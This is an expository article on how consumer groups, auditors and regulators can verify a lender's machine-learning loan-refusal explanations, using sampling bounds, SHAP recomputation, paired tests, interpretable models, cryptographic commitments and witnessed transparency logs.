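To judge the lender as a whole, the group chooses a threshold γ for how much local loss it will tolerate. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

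L_γ(E, f) = Pr[ L(E, f, x) ≥ γ ]

The applicant's letter passes with γ at 0.1. An explainability loss of 0.15 would mean that 15% of applicants got letters that fail. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to an average, which cannot distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The size of the regions also matters, because a lender can always bring the local loss down to zero by shrinking a region until it holds only the applicant. The explanation is then "we refuse people exactly like you", which is never wrong but explains nothing. The local mass of an explanation is the probability that a random applicant falls in its region, and the locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the lender gives.

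### How many letters are enough

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's audit, the group fixes a threshold γ and receives the inputs, decisions and explanations for n cases drawn independently at random from the population of applicants. It cannot choose the cases or look inside the model. It then estimates L_γ, and the estimate counts as accurate if it lies between L_{γ(1+ε₁)} − ε₂ and L_{γ(1−ε₁)} + ε₂, where ε₁ is the leeway in the threshold and ε₂ is the leeway in the share of applicants.

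Theorem 4.1 gives a number of cases that is too small. It assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3, and λ is above zero but below ε₂². It also assumes a "non-degenerate" population: for every possible applicant, at least one input has a value that a random applicant has zero probability of matching exactly, as with a weight measured to unlimited precision. Then for any auditing method there exist a model and a set of Anchors-type explanations with locality λ on which the method gives an inaccurate estimate with probability at least 1/3, whenever

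n ≤ c₀ / ( max(ε₁, ε₂) · λ^(1 − c₁ · max(ε₁, ε₂)) )

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed positive constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent of λ is close to 1, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the number of cases needed. The theorem is about the worst case, and some lenders' models may be much easier to audit.

Theorem 4.2 gives a number that is always enough. There is an auditing method that works for any population, model and explanations with locality λ. It gives an accurate estimate with probability at least 1 − δ from at most

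Õ( 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²) )

cases, where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The method splits the cases into two parts. For each person in one part, it looks in the other part for people who fall in that person's region, and counts how many received a decision that the rule did not predict. It skips anyone with too few matches and reports the share of the rest whose local loss exceeds γ.

Suppose the region in the applicant's letter contains one millionth of the population. A million sampled cases then include on average one other person from her region, and more than a third of samples that size contain no one else from it. With a single match, the rule's measured error rate is either 0% or 100%, so the group cannot tell a rule that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 30% of the time. To expect a hundred matches, the group would need 100 million cases, which is more than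 the population of the UK. The table gives the average number of matches for regions and samples of other sizes.

| Share of applicants in the region | 1,000 cases | 100,000 cases | 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The two theorems leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on how many cases the hardest models need. With tolerances of 0.01, γ at 0.1, a smallest region of one in a million and the constants from the proof, Theorem 4.1 shows that no method using up to about 12,800 cases is reliable for all models. For the same settings, the guarantee in Theorem 4.2 requires roughly a trillion cases, before constants and logarithms.

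### Why the regions are small

Regions shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a region is wide enough to include half of all applicants on each input. With two unrelated inputs, it holds a quarter of the applicants. With 20, the number in the German credit dataset that Bordt and colleagues used, it holds about one in a million. Real inputs are related (older applicants tend to have been in their jobs longer), so real regions would shrink more slowly.

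The lender could write a rule about two inputs and leave the other 18 free. That region would be large, but the rule would often be wrong if the model relies heavily on the other 18. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, a population lies on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where d is the number of inputs, and the model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. If an explanation of a decision on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 14 inputs, that limit is about one person in 1.6 million.

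Real data on credit applicants do not lie on three spheres, so this example shows a possible case rather than a typical one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few inputs.

Locality can also exaggerate the difficulty, since it depends only on the smallest region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of separate regions matters more. Its results apply to rules that predict one decision for a whole region. The paper defines α as the size of the largest possible set of applicants in which nobody falls in anybody else's region. At most a fraction 2λα of the population can have regions of mass λ or less. If α is 1,000, at most 2% of applicants have regions that cover one person in 100,000 or fewer, and the group could check the other 98% with far fewer cases than the smallest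 region would require. When α is huge or infinite, the results support the pessimistic view.

### When many people get the same reason

The group's task is easier if the lender gives the same few reasons to many people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for this case. Consistency is the probability that two people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that two people receive the same decision when one person's explanation also applies to the other, even if the other received a different explanation. For a rule that predicts one decision, sufficiency is one minus the local loss.

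Checking consistency is almost useless with refusal letters alone, because lenders normally give reasons only to people they refuse. Everyone whose letter reads "income insufficient" got the same decision, whatever the model did. The group has to test sufficiency instead, by looking for people the lender approved even though the stated reason also applied to them. This requires approved customers among the group's members and reasons specific enough to apply to other people, such as "income under £45,000" rather than "income insufficient".

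To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take each person in a sample, find the others with a matching explanation, and calculate what fraction of them received the same decision. They then average these fractions, counting anyone with no match as zero. The number of cases they need grows with the number of different explanations but does not depend on the number of inputs. Their error bound implies that, for a lender that uses 40 reasons, 1,000 random cases give a typical error of at most about 0.065.

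Their experiments show that an accurate estimate takes more cases as the number of explanations grows. They used decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, as both the model and its explanation, so the correct score was 1. On a public income dataset, very few cases were enough for an accurate estimate when the tree had 64 endpoints. With 2,048 endpoints, it took 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach 0.9.

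If every explanation is unique, no method of comparing them can show whether they are faithful. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one is perfectly faithful and the other is no better than chance. SHAP explanations come close to being unique because their values are long decimals that rarely repeat. On the income data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02, although its true value is 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, but the same rounding on a chess dataset left it at zero.

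A lender could prevent applicants from comparing their letters by quoting weights to several decimal places in each one. Applicants might prefer such letters because they look more precise and personal. To let groups of applicants check their letters, a regulator could require the lender to round its weights or choose from a fixed list of rules.

### Can a group of applicants audit a lender?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". This goes further than their theorems.

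The theorems assume random samples, which a consumer group will not have, because people with a grievance will join and satisfied borrowers mostly won't. The group's estimate of L_γ would therefore be even worse than the theorems imply. But a group that wants only to disprove a rule does not need a random sample. If the lender claims to refuse everyone in a region, one approved person from that region proves the claim wrong. If the lender in fact approved 20% of the people there, 14 of them picked at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one approved person. A lender can avoid this test by claiming only that its rule usually holds.

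The theorems also assume that the group receives one decision and one explanation per person. An auditor who can submit invented applications can place a thousand inside the applicant's region, however small. An auditor with access to the model can recompute the explanation. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend appointing someone with more access.

The assumption that data is continuous is also doubtful for credit. Applicants state their income in whole pounds and their employment in months, so many of them share the same values. If the lender sorts every input into a few bands, the methods for repeated explanations may work.

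Recipients need fewer cases to estimate an average error rate than to judge one letter. If the population were split into a million equal regions, 100,000 pooled cases would contain about 5,000 pairs of people from the same region. That is far too few to judge any one letter but enough to estimate how often the rules are wrong on average. A group might therefore find out that many of a lender's reasons are false without being able to tell which people received them. Theorem 4.1 does not rule out estimating the average, because its proof relies on models that have the same average local loss and differ only in the share of explanations above γ.

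Even a perfect result would not show whether the model used the applicant's income. Suppose almost everyone who earns under £45,000 in her region also lives in a postcode that the model marks down. A rule about income would then predict the decisions very well even if the model ignored income. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that passing their audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

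### Two applications that differ in one respect

Testers have to change income or postcode while keeping the other fixed to separate their effects. In a paired test, they submit two applications that differ in only one respect. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how associations test nightclubs this way. Several people who differ only in, say, skin colour try to get in, and conflicting decisions suggest discrimination. They call a model legitimate only if changing a forbidden input never changes its decision, whatever the other inputs are. One pair that differs only in a forbidden input but receives different decisions therefore shows that a model is not legitimate, provided that the same version scored both applications.

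A paired test works however many inputs the model uses, because the testers create a near-copy of the application instead of looking for one in a sample. If a copy with another postcode gets the loan, the applicant's postcode affected the outcome, and a letter that mentions only income leaves out an important factor. A second copy, with her own postcode and an income of £45,000, tests the lender's counterfactual claim that she would have got the loan at that income. If both copies get the loan, the letter is true but incomplete.

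Matching decisions prove much less. If a better postcode raises her score from 0.58 to 0.63 but the lender refuses both applications, the testers can't detect the effect unless they can see the scores. They can reduce this problem by choosing applicants close to the cut-off. The postcode might also count only against people who are new in their jobs, and testers would miss that if they compared two applicants with ten years' employment.

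Mismatches can arise by chance if, for example, staff handle some cases differently. Repeating the test helps show whether chance is a likely explanation. Suppose testers submit 20 pairs and the decisions differ in eight, always to the disadvantage of the same postcode. If the postcode had no effect and each mismatch was equally likely to go either way, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 1 in 128.

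Loan applications are harder to pair than visits to a nightclub. Much of the lender's information comes from the applicant's credit file, and a tester cannot create a copy of that file with a different postcode. A private tester who submits false details may also be committing fraud. A consumer group can look for members with similar applications, but two real people always differ in other ways, and close matches are rare when the lender uses many inputs. The lender could agree to score invented applications, but it would then know which ones were tests and could alter its answers.

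## Recomputing an explanation with access to the model

An auditor who holds a copy of the lender's model can run test applications without the lender seeing them. The auditor can also check the refused applicant's letter most directly, by running the same explanation method on the copy with her application and comparing the result with the letter. A match confirms the procedure claim for that copy, but the lender must separately prove that it used the same model to refuse her.

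Checking one letter this way takes little computing time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), explaining 9,000 credit decisions with ten inputs each took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per decision. Obtaining everything the calculation depends on is harder.

| What the auditor needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and structure | The auditor has nothing to run |
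| The preprocessing code, which turns an application into numbers | The model may receive different numbers from the same application |
| The application as the model received it | The auditor explains a different case |
| The explanation method and all its settings | Two honest calculations can give different reasons |
| The background data, a sample of other applicants | The auditor compares her with different people |
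| The random seed, a number that fixes the random draws | Each run gives somewhat different weights |
| The software versions | Default settings may have changed |

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. A lender might sort ages into bands or replace postcodes with regions before passing them to the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that such encoding choices change the weights from SHAP.

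### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

SHAP adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. The players here are the model's inputs, and the proceeds are its output. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i causes when the inputs arrive in random order.

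A model cannot run with blank inputs, so somebody has to choose values for the unknown ones. The usual method either takes these values from a baseline applicant, real or invented, or averages over a background sample of many applicants.

The choice of baseline can completely change how much of an output is attributed to each input. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the output stays at 0 when one input changes to 1 and rises to 1 when the other does too. Each input changes second in half of the orderings, so each gets 0.5. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ is already 1, so only the change in x₁ affects the output, and x₁ gets 1 while x₂ gets 0.

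Both calculations are correct. In the loan case, if everyone in the lender's background sample lives in the applicant's postcode, her postcode gets a weight of zero, no matter how heavily the model relies on it. An auditor who repeats the calculation with that sample will also get zero.

The lender could also change the value function by averaging the scores of people who share the applicant's known inputs, instead of mixing those inputs with other people's values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. Suppose a model gives 0 to everyone in a bad postcode and 1 to everyone else. Half of all applicants live in bad postcodes, and all of them have low incomes, while nobody else does. An applicant from a bad postcode scores 0.5 below average. The usual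 method attributes this whole difference to her postcode, while the alternative attributes 0.25 to her postcode and 0.25 to her income, even though the model does not use income.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely have a neutral baseline, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the weights. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a fault in a method if researchers state their baseline and don't present the result as the only possible one. A lender has an interest in the result, so it must commit to its method, background data and other settings before it decides the application.

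An honest lender would lose little by committing to one representative sample of reference data and using it for everyone. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between two sets of reference data has a negligible effect when their distributions match, and that the danger comes from skewed or manipulated data.

### How much difference to tolerate

Calculating Shapley values from every group of inputs means evaluating over a million groups for a model with 20 inputs. Most software instead samples some of the groups and a limited number of background applicants, so results differ between runs even when they are done honestly.

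Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations differ when the model and the application stay the same but the background sample of 100 people changes. In their opening example, from the German credit dataset, the top three factors behind a refusal were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

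Few cases were that extreme. With one type of neural network, the usual leading factor ranked first in about 96% of runs on the German data. On a larger credit dataset, it ranked first in only 70%, and two runs produced different leading factors 43% of the time. Even so, the overall distance between the two sets of weights looked negligible. An auditor who compares only the weights could accept a letter with a different main reason.

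If the lender supplies the random seed, the auditor should get the same numbers apart from rounding. But Hwang and colleagues found that one seed in a common version of SHAP had no effect when the software sampled groups instead of listing them all. The auditor should run the calculation twice with the same seed to check that the seed works.

Without a working seed, the auditor can repeat the calculation many times and check whether the lender's figures fall within the normal spread. Suppose the applicant's weights average 0.09 for income, 0.03 for length of employment and 0.01 for existing debts, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tolerance of two standard deviations would accept any income weight between 0.07 and 0.11. But if the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, debts will outrank employment in about 8% of runs. A letter that cites income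 and debts could therefore come from one honest run, or from a lender that preferred to cite debts and reran the calculation until they outranked employment, which would take about 13 runs on average.

The lender can prevent this ambiguity by averaging 100 runs. That cuts the standard deviation to 0.001, so the order of the three factors almost never changes. Hwang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread over repeated runs.

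Repeatable results can still be far from the intended ones. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background sample with a small set of typical profiles, which made the runs much more alike. But on the larger credit dataset, the top three factors differed substantially in 78% to 90% of comparisons from those calculated with the full training data.

### When recognised methods disagree

An auditor might try a second explanation method to see whether it gives the same reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. Most did not mind if the methods gave factors different weights, because different methods measure different things, but they were concerned about which factors came top, in what order, and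 whether each counted for or against the person. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had contributed to it.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which have more inputs. Chance probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used large samples or increased the number of samples until the results settled. When they asked data scientists which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or gave no way to choose.

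More recent work on credit data finds partial agreement between methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but LIME's top factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) finds LIME and two versions of SHAP consistent about loan duration and credit amount but less so about age. It treats agreement between methods as evidence about the model and disagreement as a warning against relying on any one method.

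Treating agreement between explanation methods as evidence about a model seems reasonable if nobody has adjusted the model to produce agreement. But *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and agreement is weaker evidence about a model trained this way. Disagreement does not prove dishonesty. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because they rest on different assumptions. The auditor should therefore rerun the method the lender committed to and test the reasons it gives against the model's behaviour.

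### Testing the reasons against the model

The two-input model shows how a correctly calculated explanation can still mislead. With the baseline (0, 1), any auditor will confirm that x₂ has a weight of 0. But changing x₂ from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so it would be wrong to read the zero weight as "x₂ made no difference", even though the procedure claim is true.

A standard measure of faithfulness, infidelity, compares the changes in output that the weights predict with the actual changes, and averages the squared errors:

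INFD = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here x is the application, φ is the list of weights, and I is a randomly chosen change to the inputs. The table shows the measure for the two-input model, with three equally likely changes.

| Change from (1, 1) | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Fall predicted by weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ becomes 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
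| x₂ becomes 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both become 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infidelity | | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The equal weights do better here. But if the auditor changes only x₁, the weights 1 and 0 predict the effect exactly and the equal weights do not. The test result depends on which changes the auditor tries, so the auditor should also choose them in advance. No pair of weights predicts all three changes correctly, because the effect of each input depends on the other.

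Another test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that two methods for explaining image classifiers failed it. They consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient.

Tests that change inputs can also produce applications that no real person would submit. If the auditor gives a 25-year-old applicant thirty years in her job, the model's training data probably contains no similar case, and her score may change because the application is unusual. The auditor would then learn little about how length of employment affects ordinary applicants' scores.

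One remedy is to retrain the model without the supposedly important inputs, so that records lacking them resemble its training data. But every such test requires a full retraining, and it examines a new model instead of the one that refused her. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which deals with software that detects attacks on computer networks, instead repairs each artificial record to satisfy a set of validity checks before the model scores it. A loan auditor could use similar rules about age and employment, although a repair may alter several inputs at once and make it harder to tell which one changed the score.

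For one applicant, the auditor can avoid most of these problems by testing the specific statements in her letter with realistic changes to her application. Running it with incomes from £20,000 to £60,000 in £1,000 steps takes 41 queries and shows where, if anywhere, her score reaches 0.65. Repeating those queries with a different postcode shows whether postcode also affects her score, even if the effect is too small to change the decision.

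### Provable bounds on Shapley values

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that can remove the uncertainty from sampling by calculating provable lower and upper bounds on a neural network's Shapley values. It starts by considering all possible groups of inputs together and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest outputs the network could give for any of them. The algorithm uses these limits to bound each Shapley value, and the bounds are usually wide at first.

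The algorithm then picks an input and splits the groups into those that include it and those that leave it out. It calculates new lower and upper limits for each part and keeps splitting where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. A part needs no more splitting once its two limits are equal, so the algorithm can often finish without examining every group. With enough time, the limits always meet at the exact value.

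The true Shapley value is guaranteed to lie between the bounds for that network, application and background sample. If the lender reports 0.09 for income and the bounds are 0.02 and 0.04, its figure is wrong, whether through dishonesty or sampling error. The auditor and the lender no longer have to agree on how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

The table gives median times over ten cases per dataset, with 100 background records, on one graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

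| Dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers | Listing every group | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | One of 8 neurons | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | Three of 64 | Out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | Two of 32 | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | Two of 8 | Out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | Not reached |
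| Sonar signals | 60 | Two of 32 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Bounds within 10% may be too wide to check a refusal letter. If the network's output is the applicant's score of 0.58, these bounds allow an error of 0.058 either way. The ranges for income (0.09) and employment (0.03) would then overlap, and the auditor could not tell which mattered more. Bounds within 1% would separate income, employment and debts.

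These networks are small, and the number of inputs does not fully determine the difficulty. Boetius and colleagues could not obtain tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs. They calculated exact values for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 neurons, and the time grew in proportion to network size. But those networks all classified mushrooms, a task that a network with two neurons did with 96% accuracy. A lender's network with hundreds of inputs might be far harder.

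A lender that uses decision trees does not need this algorithm, because efficient exact methods exist for them. Exact values depend on the baseline as much as estimates do. For the two-input model with the baseline (0, 1), the algorithm would prove that the weights are exactly 1 and 0. The auditor also needs the network's parameters, which the developer may refuse to share. Cryptographic proofs can let the auditor check a calculation while the model stays secret.

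### Models that need no separate explanation

The lender could avoid most of this work by using a model people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs.

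Credit applications are data of this kind. If the lender used a simple points system and published it, the applicant could check the lender's explanation without an auditor. She could add up her points and compare the total with the cut-off, then test the lender's counterfactual by working out how many points another £15,000 of income would have added.

Critics reply that readable models can be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues, for example, write that complex models often predict better than simple ones. In lending, applicants bear part of the harm, since a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 applications. But the difference in accuracy depends on the data, and the lender can measure it by building both kinds of model. A regulator could reasonably require that comparison before accepting a model nobody can read.

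Another objection is that a readable model may not help people make better decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. It argues that explanations help only if they let a person verify that the advice is correct, as a highlighted path does for a maze, and that lists of important factors rarely do. It cites two studies in which readable models did not significantly improve decisions compared with models that had separate explanations. Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing mistakes.

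These findings are a good reason to doubt that a loan officer would catch the model's errors by reading its points table. They are much less relevant to an applicant who wants to know whether her letter describes the model accurately. She can check the letter against the table even if nobody can verify whether she would have repaid the loan. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decision-making and exclude audits.

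A points system still leaves the lender some choice over the reasons it gives, because they depend on which group it compares the applicant with. The lender may also want to keep its points table secret, and the applicant would then need an auditor again. Even if the lender publishes the table, it could score her with a different one.

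## Fixing the record before a dispute begins

An auditor who reruns the model depends on the lender to hand over the model and the application it really used. By then the lender knows that the applicant has complained, and it has had time to edit its files. Kroll and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that logs are ordinary computer files, so whoever controls them can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. Swapping one version of a program for another is just as easy. They mention US elections in which officials used updated, uncertified voting software instead of the version that had passed the tests.

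"Accountable Algorithms" proposes that, before anyone complains, organisations publish short values called cryptographic commitments, which fix their software, inputs and decisions without revealing them. The paper's example is the US lottery for 50,000 residence visas. The State Department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and another to the list of applications. A court could later check whether anyone had altered either.

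### Sealing data that stays secret

These values come from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an income in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash does not hide data that people can guess. If the lender published the hash of the applicant's income, a stranger could hash every whole number of pounds up to a million and see which one matched. The lender therefore adds a long random number, called the opening key, before hashing:

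c = H(k, m)

Here m is the data, k is the opening key, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The commitment is a short published value that fixes the hidden data, so nobody can change the data later unnoticed. It is hiding if c reveals nothing useful about m while k stays secret, and binding if the lender cannot find different data and a different key that give the same c. To open the commitment, the lender reveals m and k, and anyone can then recompute c. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, except that people can copy and publish it freely and nobody has to guard it.

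### From the model to the receipt

Before the lender starts using version 6 of its model, it puts the weights, the preprocessing code, the cut-off of 0.65, and the explanation method with its settings and background data into one file and publishes a commitment to that file. Since the lender does not yet know who will apply, it cannot design the model to turn down a particular person. A separate developer can check that the commitment matches the version it delivered, and then sign the commitment.

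The lender must also announce which version is in force and from when. Otherwise it could commit to fifty models in advance and choose among them as each application arrived.

A lender that has committed to its method could still rerun LIME, which samples at random, until it liked the result. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating the random seed from several numbers, not all controlled by the same party. The lender could combine a secret number it committed to earlier, a number the applicant writes on her form, and an identifier that neither of them can change, which would leave it exactly one seed for her case.

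When the lender makes its decision, it sends the applicant a receipt containing the time, the commitment to version 6, and separate commitments to her inputs, her score and decision, and her explanation. It also sends her the committed data, except the model, with the opening keys. The lender digitally signs the receipt with a key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The lender therefore cannot plausibly deny later that it issued the receipt.

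On the same day, the applicant can check that the lender recorded an income of £30,000 and eighteen months of employment. She also keeps this evidence if the lender later deletes its own records, which the law may allow after six months.

### Four decisions in a tree

A receipt shows what the lender told one applicant, but the lender could still show the regulator a different set of records. To prevent this, the lender also enters every receipt in an append-only log, which lets it add entries but not change or remove them.

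Certificate Transparency is a working precedent. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, and a wrongly issued certificate could let an impostor pose as a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs of these certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

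These logs use a Merkle tree, which condenses all the entries into a single hash. Suppose the lender has made four decisions and the applicant's was the third.

```
               root
             /      \
          h12        h34
         /   \      /   \
       h1    h2   h3    h4
       |     |    |     |
       R1    R2   R3    R4
```

R1 to R4 are the receipts, and h1 to h4 are their hashes. The lender hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, which it publishes.

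To prove that the applicant's receipt is in the log, the lender gives her h4 and h12, which together are called an inclusion proof. She hashes her own receipt to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If her result matches the published root, the log contains her receipt exactly as she holds it. Changing one character of R3 would change h3, h34 and the root. She learns nothing about the other three applicants because she sees only hashes.

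An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of decisions adds only one level. A tree of one million decisions needs 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Someone other than the lender can run the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for services that log signed statements and issue receipts, much as a notary would. The service does not need to be able to read the statements. The standard was written for software supply chains, but its design does not depend on what the statements contain.

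### When the lender keeps two logs

The root changes whenever the lender adds a receipt, so outsiders need a way to check that the old entries are still there. Suppose the log grows from four decisions to eight. The new root is the hash of the old root and a second hash, which covers decisions five to eight. The lender supplies the second hash as a consistency proof, and anyone who saved the old root can combine the two and compare the result with the new root. If the lender had rewritten R3, the result would not match. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues give a limit that works out at 21 for a million entries.

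A dishonest lender could still pass all these tests by keeping two logs. It could show the applicant a log in which version 6 refused her, and the regulator one in which version 7 did. Each log would grow consistently, and neither party would see the other's root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can evade their checks this way, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

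Witnesses greatly reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an outside organisation that stores the latest root it has seen from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature as a statement that the root belonged to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen as of the stated time. The lender can send the signatures with the inclusion proof, so the applicant does not have to contact the witnesses.

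Suppose the regulator names five witnesses and tells everyone to reject a root with fewer than three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one of the five would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if a root needs N signatures from M witnesses, the lender needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses to keep two logs. Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder, but it also means fewer witnesses can block a new root by going offline or refusing to sign.

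| Signatures required out of five | Dishonest witnesses needed for two logs | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

This works only if everybody relies on the same five witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging digital signatures, noted that a log could show entirely different trees to two groups of witnesses if its users had no witnesses in common. The regulator, not the lender, should therefore choose the list of witnesses. Applicants could also compare roots with each other, but A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, observes that this requires broad participation.

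Witnesses must also be independent of each other. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 witness devices, but that a single team operates them and stakes its reputation on the network. A lender that persuaded or hacked that team might not need to approach the custodians.

The technology is still at an early stage. In 2026, transparency.dev was still preparing its production witness, and the network operator IPng described its own as under construction on its *Certificate Transparency* page. But IPng had tested a trial witness with 50,000 logs, so a few witnesses could probably serve every lender in a country.

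### Who holds what

| Party | What it holds | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her receipt, data, opening keys and inclusion proof | What the lender recorded about her at the time |
| Witnesses | The latest root and the size of the log | That the lender has not rewritten the log they saw |
| Lender | The log, the applicants' data and the opening keys | That its records are the original ones |
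| Developer | Its model, and perhaps the model's opening key | Which version the lender committed to |
| Auditor | A copy of the model and its opening key, if it has been given them | That it is testing the committed version |
| Regulator | The right to make the others open their commitments | Whether the committed model gives the recorded scores |

The regulator needs the right to make the lender open its commitments because the commitments alone do not show that the recorded model produced the recorded score. The applicant's receipt could name version 6 and a score of 0.58 even if version 6 would have given her 0.70. To check, the regulator makes the lender open the commitment to the model, then runs the model on her inputs. ExpProof combines commitments with cryptographic proofs so that the model can stay secret.

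The lender might be unable or unwilling to open a commitment, perhaps because it committed to a meaningless file or deleted the opening key to hide something embarrassing. Kroll and colleagues note that outsiders would then know the lender had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an authority could punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing file, much as US courts can when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Without such a rule, a lender with a discriminatory model would be better off deleting the key than revealing the model.

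### False entries

A log proves that a record has not changed since the lender wrote it, but not that the record was true. If the applicant's credit file understates her income, the log will preserve the mistake. The lender could also score her with a secret model but name version 6 on her receipt. Witnesses would sign the root in both cases, because they never look at the entries.

The log still makes lying riskier. A lender that wants to lie has to do so on the day of the decision, before it knows who will complain, and it cannot revise the lie later. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency does not prevent dishonesty but makes people accountable for it. For example, the regulator could pick 100 receipts at random and rerun them. If version 6 failed to reproduce 5% of the lender's recorded scores, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of those scores.

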